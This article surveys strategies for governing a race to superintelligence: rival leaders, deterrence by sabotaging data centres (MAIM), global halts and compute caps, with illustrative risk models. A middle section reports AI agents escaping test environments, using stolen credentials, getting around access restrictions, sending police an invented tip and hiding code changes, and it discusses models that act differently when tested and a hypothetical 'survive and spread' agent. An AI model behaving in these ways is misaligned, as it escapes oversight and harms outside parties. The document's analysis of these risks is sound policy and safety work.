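# Strategies that trust no actor to lead advanced AI

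## The idea that nobody can safely lead

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, and governments have begun to treat who builds it first as a matter of national security. A government that takes the prospect seriously has roughly three options. It can back one leader in the race, usually itself or an alliance it belongs to. It can let many developers compete. Or it can try to stop everyone, including its own companies, from building it.

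Some AI strategies start from the claim that no company, state, alliance or international body can safely be the first to build superintelligence. Some supporters of these strategies would have states threaten each other's AI projects, some want a treaty that halts the work worldwide, and some want a legal limit on the computing power used to build a model.

Letting many actors compete also picks no winner, but for a more optimistic reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe supporters of this approach as wanting no testing requirements for developers, free sale of AI chips and open release of models. These supporters argue that export controls on chips would concentrate power, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the approach, and their summary of it is ungenerous. They answer that a cure for an engineered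 virus takes far longer to develop than the virus takes to spread, and that power and water utilities often run software that goes unpatched for years.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a more positive case for open competition. One of its examples is a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data and the training code. The consortium owns the model, and Mozilla argues that it could not have rented one like it from anyone.

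### Two strategies that name a leader

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes the bluntest call for a leader in its first recommendation. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for American security. In November 2024 the commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). They proposed two measures, neither of which concerns the safety of the resulting system. Leading AI, cloud and data centre companies would work on multiyear government contracts, and the secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue.

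The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition comes close to superintelligence, so the proposal belongs in this debate even though it uses the term "AGI". All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they were voting on 32 recommendations at once, so the unanimous vote is little indication of how hard any of them had thought about this one.

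Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more guarded case in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Its argument begins with the claim that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". If one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, and nobody can make them stop. Amodei most wants to prevent an authoritarian lead, and worries most about the Chinese Communist Party.

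Amodei writes that democracies should refuse to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres, because China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. That would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. A common legal framework would govern the race among their own companies. Amodei does not expect the buffer to last, because China will eventually make its own chips. He also does not regard democracies or AI companies as inherently safe, and places both lower on the same list of worries.

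The plan depends on the leaders using their lead to be cautious, even though each company in the coalition still competes with the others. The essay's remedies also fit Anthropic's market position well, as Kahn observed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026), without accusing Amodei of insincerity. By September, Amodei had moved some way from his January position, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly.

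The commission proposes one national programme, while Amodei proposes that a group of friendly countries be ahead of everyone else, with several companies competing within the group.

### Concepts

Amodei's essay illustrates the scale of superintelligence with a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who live in a data centre and take ten actions for every one that the rest of the world takes. Amodei calls this "powerful AI" and defines it as AI that beats Nobel laureates in most relevant fields. A chess program that beats every human falls well short of this because it can do nothing else.

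Developers produce AI models by training them: a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training tasks. *Training compute* is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 of them a second. Ten thousand such chips, running flat out for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform

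10^15 × 10^4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A thousand chips would reach the same total in 1,000 days. A rule about total FLOP therefore applies to both projects, while a rule about the size of a data centre might apply only to the first. Chips matter to every strategy in this debate because they are physical and scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to uranium in the nuclear age.

Progress in AI comes from better methods as well as more computing power, and AI may take over the work of finding those methods. *Intelligence recursion* is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. The company makes 10,000 copies, which work around the clock. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to a factor of ten, a decade of AI development would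 fit into a year. Companies today use AI systems to assist human researchers, which does not count as recursion by this definition. The difference matters because people can still inspect one generation before they build the next.

If such a process moved too fast for its overseers to keep up, the result would be a *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts outside meaningful human control, whoever built it. This could also happen without recursion. In another of Hendrycks and colleagues' scenarios, a single person releases a capable agent with the instruction to "survive and spread", and the agent copies itself into scattered data centres and steals the money it needs to keep running.

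Another danger is *abuse of control*, in which the system does exactly what its owner orders, but the orders are harmful. Amodei describes a government whose AI reads everyone's electronic communications and compiles a complete list of people who disagree with the government. Better engineering might one day remove the danger of losing control without preventing abuse. It could even make abuse easier, since a dictator would find a perfectly obedient machine most useful.

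On the largest scale, abuse of control could mean a *strategic monopoly*, which is power so far ahead of rivals, including their nuclear deterrents, that one state could impose its will on all others. Nuclear deterrence works partly because an attacker cannot find every submarine. If AI let one state track all of them, locate every mobile launcher on land, and shoot down whatever missiles survived a first strike, that state could threaten anyone without fearing retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure but leaves its missiles working. Nobody has shown that a strategic monopoly is technically possible. Amodei concedes that the nuclear deterrent may hold, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on it.

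*Concentration* means that one actor holds the most advanced AI, and *diffusion* means that several do. The commission's programme would be an extreme case of concentration if it won its race. Open-weight models promote diffusion. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

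### The frontier in December 2026

American companies lead in advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. China is the closest rival, and its laboratories make the best open-weight models, which are a few months behind.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap by taking each leading open-weight model's score on a common index and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases started with similar gaps, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for the Chinese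 model DeepSeek-R1.

Other measurements roughly agree. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026 on its own index. The gap is wider in hacking skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the best open-weight model more than half a year behind.

These figures cover only published models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They also compare downloadable models with closed ones, which corresponds only loosely to comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies can keep their best models closed too. Still, the figures suggest that the most advanced AI is fairly widespread at present. Within about half a year of the leader releasing a model, anyone with enough chips can have a comparable one.

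Intelligence recursion could change that quickly. If one company's progress sped up tenfold, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, a rival three months behind would be two and a half years behind at the old pace. Amodei also worries about a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps its owner build the next and the leader becomes hard to catch.

Some forecasters now expect the conditions for this very soon. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", revised its dates on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of the forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. A few months earlier, the member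 who expected it soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had put the chance of an effect this large by November below 4 per cent.

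That conclusion relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group's separate extrapolations run from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, and its members could not settle why their old model had missed the change. The exact year is therefore doubtful, but a treaty or an inspection system could easily take longer to set up than even the later of those dates allows. Lifland and colleagues also say that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the weights as well, which complicates matters for anyone who hopes to lead.

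### Three strategies that name no leader

Deterrence relies on the threat of sabotage. Under what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that seeks AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable its project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing the data centre. The threat is meant to keep states from trying.

A global halt is a binding worldwide stop to work that could lead to superintelligence, though people could still use current AI. A treaty would bind all its members at once, so a state could stop without fearing that a rival would continue.

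A compute cap is a legal limit on training compute, and sometimes on how fast a model may run. It regulates chips and the hours they run, which inspectors can count. A cap could be part of a halt or be adopted without one.

All three raise the question of how widely advanced AI should be held if no one can be trusted to lead. People who fear abuse of control may want several powers to hold it so that each can check the others. One closely watched project, or none at all, may appeal more to people who fear loss of control, if they see every additional holder as another chance of disaster.

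The other question is whether a leader would emerge anyway. Somebody has to carry out the sabotage or inspect the data centres. A freeze may leave whoever was ahead when it began still ahead years later, and a treaty may let one international project build what it forbids everyone else to build. Any of these actors could become a *de facto leader*, an actor that gains a decisive advantage in AI, or decisive authority over it, under a scheme meant to let nobody lead.

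## Reasons for distrusting every candidate, and what each implies

Someone who fears only a Chinese superintelligence has a reason to back the United States, and someone in Beijing who fears an American one may back China. Strategies that trust no actor to lead need an objection that applies to every company, state, alliance and international body. Their supporters offer three. Nobody may be competent to control a superintelligence, however good their motives. Whoever did control one could use it to seize power. And a leader with harmless intentions may be unable to convince rivals that its intentions will stay harmless. These objections lead to different policies, and in one respect to opposite ones.

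### Competence

Unlike ordinary software, which follows instructions a programmer wrote, a trained AI model gets its behaviour largely from its weights, which are numbers nobody can read well enough to know what the model will do in a new situation. Aguirre (2025) concludes in *Keep the Future Human* that a superintelligence would be inherently uncontrollable, because people cannot control what they can neither understand nor predict. He argues that its owner would gain no power from it, because people would either hand power to the system or have it taken from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they include well-meaning builders in that "anyone".

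*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways training can go wrong. First, the rewards used in training only approximate what the trainers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect them. Second, a system can earn its rewards for the wrong reasons, because many different goals produce the same good behaviour in training, and the differences may appear only once the system is in use. Testing is a limited safeguard, because the most advanced systems can frequently tell that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

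If advanced AI is impossible to control, a careful laboratory will fail to control it just as a reckless one will. If control is only difficult, the careful laboratory has better odds, and it becomes reasonable to ask who would take the most care. The evidence does not settle whether control is possible. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

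In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) make an argument about speed, without taking a position on the odds. A superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage only if it outclasses every rival's AI and army. That requires very rapid progress, since rivals could keep up with slow progress or interfere with it. Rapid progress leaves little time to develop controls, and controls that worked on one generation may fail on the next. So a leader with a more decisive lead is more likely to lose control of the system that provides it.

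AI companies lost control of their own models on a small scale in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had reached the open internet. Anthropic later identified two recurring faults in these incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

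Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reported that Claude had sent the police an invented tip. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

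Other evidence is more encouraging. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 and found a very low, but not negligible, risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has also made substantial progress against the blackmail that earlier models used in staged scenarios, although its newer case studies include one agent altering records and another hiding a change to code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects a model trying to break out of a test, blocks the action and alerts a person.

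Engineers make most technologies safe by finding the cause of each failure and fixing it. This works only while failures are small enough to learn from. The failures of 2026 were that small, and the developers could still pause the models and correct them afterwards. They might not be able to do that with a superintelligence. The record is therefore a better reason to trust these companies with today's models than with superintelligence.

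Distrust of competence therefore favours as few builders as possible, whoever they are.

### Intentions

Katzke and Futerman point out that even if engineers learn to control superintelligence, an advantage large enough to defeat foreign armies would work just as well at home. In an American project, one company, one project leader or one part of the national security establishment might hold that advantage, and it would make a coup far easier for any of them to carry out.

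Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes these people refuse. An AI that could do their jobs and always obeyed would remove that obstacle. Katzke and Futerman therefore want any superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Designing such a system would take political philosophy and public debate as well as engineering, and they think a race to build superintelligence would leave no room for the philosophy or the debate.

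Power could also concentrate without a coup. Aguirre describes a few giant companies whose AI absorbs large parts of economic and social life, and which might then take over governments or be taken over by them.

In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to race for advanced AI and hoped to rely on the wisdom of the framers of its constitution. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States remained democratic, but they doubt that it would after winning the race.

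The danger depends on a small group having exclusive control. If several companies had comparable systems, or if courts, legislators and many employees had to approve each important use, a plotter would need to win over far more people. Distrust of intentions can therefore be a reason to spread control of advanced AI more widely, whereas distrust of competence is a reason to do the opposite.

### Assurances

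Even a competent and benevolent leader would face distrust, because its rivals must decide how to respond before they can know what it is like. Hendrycks and colleagues consider two outcomes of a rival's project. If the rival loses control of its AI, every state is in danger. If it keeps control, it can end the other states' independence. Governments therefore have reason to fear the project even if nobody involved has bad intentions. Such fears have prompted extreme proposals before. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

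*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers preventive war particularly plausible when a state will not or cannot commit in advance not to dominate others. Such a commitment is hard to make credible. States keep promises to each other partly because the other side can punish a breach, and a state with a decisive advantage no longer has to fear punishment. Governments also change, so a sincere president may leave the system to a successor who promised nothing. China officially pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, but Katzke and Futerman note that its recent nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on the pledge.

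They see only three ways for a state to reach superintelligence without a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not have realised what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. It might work in secret, but rivals could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or rivals might hold off attacking because they expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Espionage does not help, because if rivals can steal the work, the leader loses its lead, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

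How states should respond depends on what a lone winner would gain. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people who favour racing see the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*. Katzke and Futerman think it is really a *trust dilemma*. The numbers below show how well one state does in each outcome. Only their order within a row matters.

| | Both hold back | It races, rival holds back | It holds back, rival races | Both race |
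|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 against 3 if the rival holds back, 2 against 0 if it races). In the trust dilemma, racing is better only if the rival is also racing. If the rival holds back, a state does much better by holding back too (10 against 2), because even a lone winner risks war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political system. Such states would stop if each could be sure that the other had stopped. The trust dilemma describes the United States and China only if their leaders believe in those dangers. A leader who thinks advanced AI is easy to control, and who does not fear a coup, may still prefer to win alone.

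There are also reasons to think rivals would react less violently. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, rivals have less to fear from a leader and need less reassurance.

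Rivals who distrust each other's assurances might accept either a single project that they could all inspect or several projects of similar strength, so this distrust does not by itself favour concentration or diffusion. Under MAIM, each state relies on its ability to sabotage the others' projects instead of trusting them.

### The candidates compared

Aguirre observes that every company and country in the race believes it would be the best steward of the power it seeks. Some of these beliefs are less unfounded than others.

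AI companies know the most about controlling advanced models, and some of their conduct in 2026 was good. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI paused some work too. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR wide access to investigate the incidents and let employees share confidential information with METR.

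The agreement with METR also covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree. OpenAI has also promised to allow outside safety monitors into the company, according to ABC News. Such scrutiny makes it harder for a company to hide a problem, but it depends on the company's continued consent.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is harder to interpret. The company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.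 The public has two incompatible accounts and no good way to choose between them. A foreign government trying to judge OpenAI's promises would have the same difficulty.

A company also leads only as long as its government lets it. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline for a time. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) records a worry that attackers could bypass the models' safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blames much of it on personality clashes. The two sides had already quarrelled over a foreign customer that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut the customer off without needing a threat.

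The episode counts both for and against the United States as a leader. Its government can restrain a powerful company within days, which would be useful if the company were reckless. But a few officials made the decision, in a dispute where personal relations seem to have mattered, and the same officials would have great influence over an American superintelligence. The country does have courts, elections and a free press, so a would-be dictator would face more resistance there than in most places. Still, Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. They also judged in October that the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

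China has weaker internal checks, so there is especially strong reason to distrust its intentions. Katzke and Futerman cite Xi Jinping's accumulation of power as an example of what happens without such checks. But China may be less eager to lead than American politicians suppose. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race nor public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that actors associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Still, public behaviour is limited evidence about a secretive government. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

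A democratic alliance would be harder to corrupt than a single democracy if each member could actually block misuse. That is doubtful if American companies own the models and run them in American data centres. An alliance would also do little to reassure the states outside it. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which they think gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

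Of the candidates, an international body could best reassure rivals, because they would belong to it and could watch the work from inside. Rendall and colleagues compare proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. They expect some of the same obstacles, and the Soviet Union never accepted the Baruch Plan. International membership also would not solve the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence, and anyone who captured the body's leadership would have the same opportunity for abuse as a national leader.

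### An illustrative calculation

No candidate is best on every criterion, so choosing among them means trading one danger for another. A small model makes this trade-off explicit, using illustrative numbers rather than measured ones.

Suppose that a single leader loses control of its system with probability *m*. If it keeps control, it abuses its power with probability *a*. The chance of disaster is

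m + (1 − m)a.

Now suppose that *n* rivals each build a superintelligence. Each loses control with probability *r*, and war breaks out with probability *w*. The world escapes only if every rival keeps control and there is no war, so the chance of disaster is

1 − (1 − r)^n (1 − w).

This second formula has no term for abuse, on the assumption that the rivals keep each other in check.

Let *m* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.30. The single leader's risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37. For three rivals, let *r* = 0.15, which is higher than *m* because competitors hurry, and let *w* = 0.10. Their risk is 1 − 0.85^3 × 0.90, or about 0.45, so the single leader is safer. If *a* rises to 0.50, the leader's risk becomes 0.55 and the three rivals are safer. The two risks are equal when *a* is about 0.39.

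A halt fails with probability *f*, after which the rivals race as before. If it holds, the people who enforce it may abuse their authority, with probability *e*. The risk is

f × (rivals' risk) + (1 − f)e.

With f = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the first set of numbers gives 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40. The last row of the table covers the case where control is very hard for everyone, with m = r = 0.60 and *a* back at 0.30.

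| Assumption | One leader | Three rivals | Halt that fails 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of numbers | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Abuse more likely (a = 0.50) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Control very hard (m = r = 0.60) | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

When control is very hard, all the options are terrible, but three attempts are much worse than one. Distrust of competence is therefore a poor argument for diffusion. It doesn't automatically justify a halt either, because a halt that collapses leaves the world with three hurried projects. On the first set of numbers, a halt is safer than the single leader if the halt's chance of failure is below about 69 per cent, which is not a demanding standard.

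Small changes can reverse these rankings. With two rivals instead of three, the rivals' risk on the first set of numbers falls from 0.45 to 0.35, below the leader's. The leader's formula also leaves out any war that rivals might start to stop it, although distrust of the leader's assurances is a reason to expect one. Giving the leader the same 10 per cent chance of war raises its risk from 0.37 to 0.43 and removes most of its advantage.

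The model also treats the rivals' failures as independent. If control is impossible for the reasons Aguirre gives, the rivals would all fail together. With perfectly correlated failures, three attempts are no riskier than one, and the rivals' risk falls to 0.24 on the first set of numbers and 0.64 when control is very hard, both below the single leader's risk. The case for fewer attempts therefore depends on some projects failing where others would have succeeded.

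The model also leaves out what people lose by waiting, such as medical treatments that a safe superintelligence might have found, so it makes the halt look better than it should. It treats a coup, a war and human extinction as equally bad. Anyone who considers extinction far worse than dictatorship should give *m* and *r* more weight than *a*, which makes one careful leader look better and three hurried rivals look worse.

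### The case for the least bad candidate

People who would trust a leader can accept much of this, but they reply that distrust is a matter of degree and that refusing the least bad candidate may hand the lead to a worse one. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, illustrate this reasoning. Suppose the US government estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that, if it doesn't, China will build it and then either lose control or dominate everyone else. If the US government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build.

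Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner would use part of a comfortable lead to work on safety. He would also use the lead to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing, but they describe another argument for moving fast. To learn how to control advanced systems, researchers may need to study them and use them as assistants, so a careful developer that slows down may also slow safety research.

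The model can represent this reply by replacing the three rivals that follow a failed halt with a single reckless leader (m = 0.20, a = 0.60), whose risk is 0.68. A halt that fails 80 per cent of the time then carries a risk of 0.58, far above the better leader's 0.37. To be the safer choice, the halt would have to hold about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent before. How much distrust justifies a halt therefore depends heavily on who would take over if it failed.

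The reply also has weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack before the United States reaches superintelligence and Washington cares enough about safety to give up part of its lead. The 20 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example also depends on what the United States does. An American race would probably raise it, and an agreement that both sides could check would lower it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible because deterrence and cooperation can influence the opponent's decision.

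## How threatened sabotage is meant to prevent a monopoly

A government has little reason to start a project that it expects to fail or to do it more harm than good. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this logic of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, came out in March 2025.

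They were arguing against an American "Manhattan Project" that would build superintelligence first and then tell other countries what to do. Hendrycks discussed that plan in a podcast the same month, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He thought China was too close behind for the United States to count on a long lead. He also thought nobody could keep such a project secret, since satellites would show the data centre and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

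### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the premise that a superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not its builder kept control of it. The summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* concludes that rivals would probably threaten or use sabotage in either case. Rivals can therefore agree that the project should be stopped even if they disagree about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

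States' fear of domination depends more on the gap between them than on how advanced any one of them is, and intelligence recursion could widen that gap quickly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, adds that even allies would have reason to worry about a recursion, because they too would suffer if it escaped control.

The next step in the argument is that rivals can act on these fears. Building the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres that give off a lot of heat, so developers cannot easily hide them or put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also consider security at most laboratories remarkably lax, and the supply chain for the best chips fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its work on AI.

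Rivals have both the motive and the means to disrupt a bid for dominance. A government that knows this expects rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds, so it does not make the bid. If every capable government reasons this way, nobody gets a monopoly or has to carry out the threat.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney restate the argument with the United States ahead of China. For the argument to work, China must prefer risking war to accepting American domination, and the United States must prefer giving up some AI development to fighting China. If the first assumption is false, China will not carry out its threat of sabotage, and if the second is false, the United States may ignore the threat. Even if both are true, the governments might misjudge each other's preferences.

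Under MAIM, states can limit sabotage to AI projects that cross a *red line*, an activity that a state says, or lets rivals infer, would trigger its intervention. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the clearest candidate. They would not use "AGI" because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. Not all dangerous abilities would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses would matter less to a superpower than one that could locate its nuclear submarines. Terrorists might use the AI's knowledge of viruses, but an AI that found the submarines could take away the superpower's ability to answer a nuclear attack.

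### The escalation ladder

Nuclear strategists use the term "escalation ladder" for a series of increasingly hostile actions, each of which leaves room for something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder with five broad steps.

| Step | What the intervening state does | Would the target know? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about the project | Usually not |
| Covert sabotage | Disrupts the project in secret | Perhaps not |
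| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts the project openly through computer networks | Yes |
| Physical attack | Damages the project's facilities by force | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | Yes |

Espionage comes first because a state has to know what a rival is doing before it can decide whether to object. The later steps give it ways to apply pressure short of war. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post announcing the paper, Hendrycks wrote that interventions could range from covert operations to physical damage. The paper says some leaders may contemplate physical attacks if lesser measures fail, but that such attacks are probably unnecessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same sequence of steps, and adds that the threat alone might lead countries to police their own projects and avoid provocative work.

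Hendrycks and Khoja also see the steps as a way to communicate. If a rival continues despite a warning, a stronger intervention shows that the objection was serious and that worse may follow. A state that ignores several of these signals also reveals something about its intentions.

Covert sabotage is a poor way to warn a rival, because a government that cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary engineering failure does not know it has been warned. A state that wants to show what it will not tolerate has to act where the other side can see it. Covert sabotage can still slow a project, and the failure may make the government less willing to pay for another attempt. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work even when nobody knows who was responsible.

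The idea of using force against a data centre predates MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted force to back an agreement, whereas under MAIM a state can threaten force without one.

### Keeping projects vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that keeping this standoff stable will take effort. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so that a limited act of sabotage is not mistaken for the start of a war. Each side should also know that the other is prepared to act, because a threat cannot deter a government that is unaware of it.

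They recommend building large data centres far from cities. An attack on an AI project would then be less likely to kill large numbers of people, and the victim's government would face less pressure to respond with a wider war. Hendrycks compares this to when nuclear strategists began to favour aiming missiles at military bases rather than cities.

Hendrycks recommends that states not harden their AI projects against each other. A data centre that rivals could not sabotage would look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and they might attack before it was finished. He wants companies to protect their models from terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, but gives much less priority to protecting them from a superpower's intelligence services. He thinks that would be daunting, take years, hurt competitiveness and make rivals more anxious about what was going on inside the projects.

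An American company that followed this advice would have to accept that China could probably see much of its work, and might also have to accept the theft of its models. One reader, defending the paper in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that stealing a model's weights can count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. The theft would also give a dangerous system to a second owner, which would worry people who fear loss of control more than monopoly.

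Inspections would reduce the reliance on spies. They would help a state tell an attempt at recursion from a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots, and so avoid sabotaging the latter by mistake. Hendrycks cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, whose members allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. A state could use its ability to sabotage a project as leverage to demand access for inspectors.

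However, a company will not want foreign inspectors to read its code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could read it on site and report only whether the project complies. Nobody had such an inspector ready when they wrote, and Hendrycks called for technical work on it. Both governments would also need to trust the inspecting AI, which is a lot to require in a plan that assumes distrust.

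Governments could adopt some of these measures alone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They think deterrence can lead to cooperation, because a state that already fears sabotage has a reason to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The acronym alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Neither attacks, because neither would survive the retaliation. MAD depends on both sides being vulnerable, so missile defences can make both less safe. A country with a good missile shield could strike first without much fear of retaliation, so its enemy might attack before the shield was complete.

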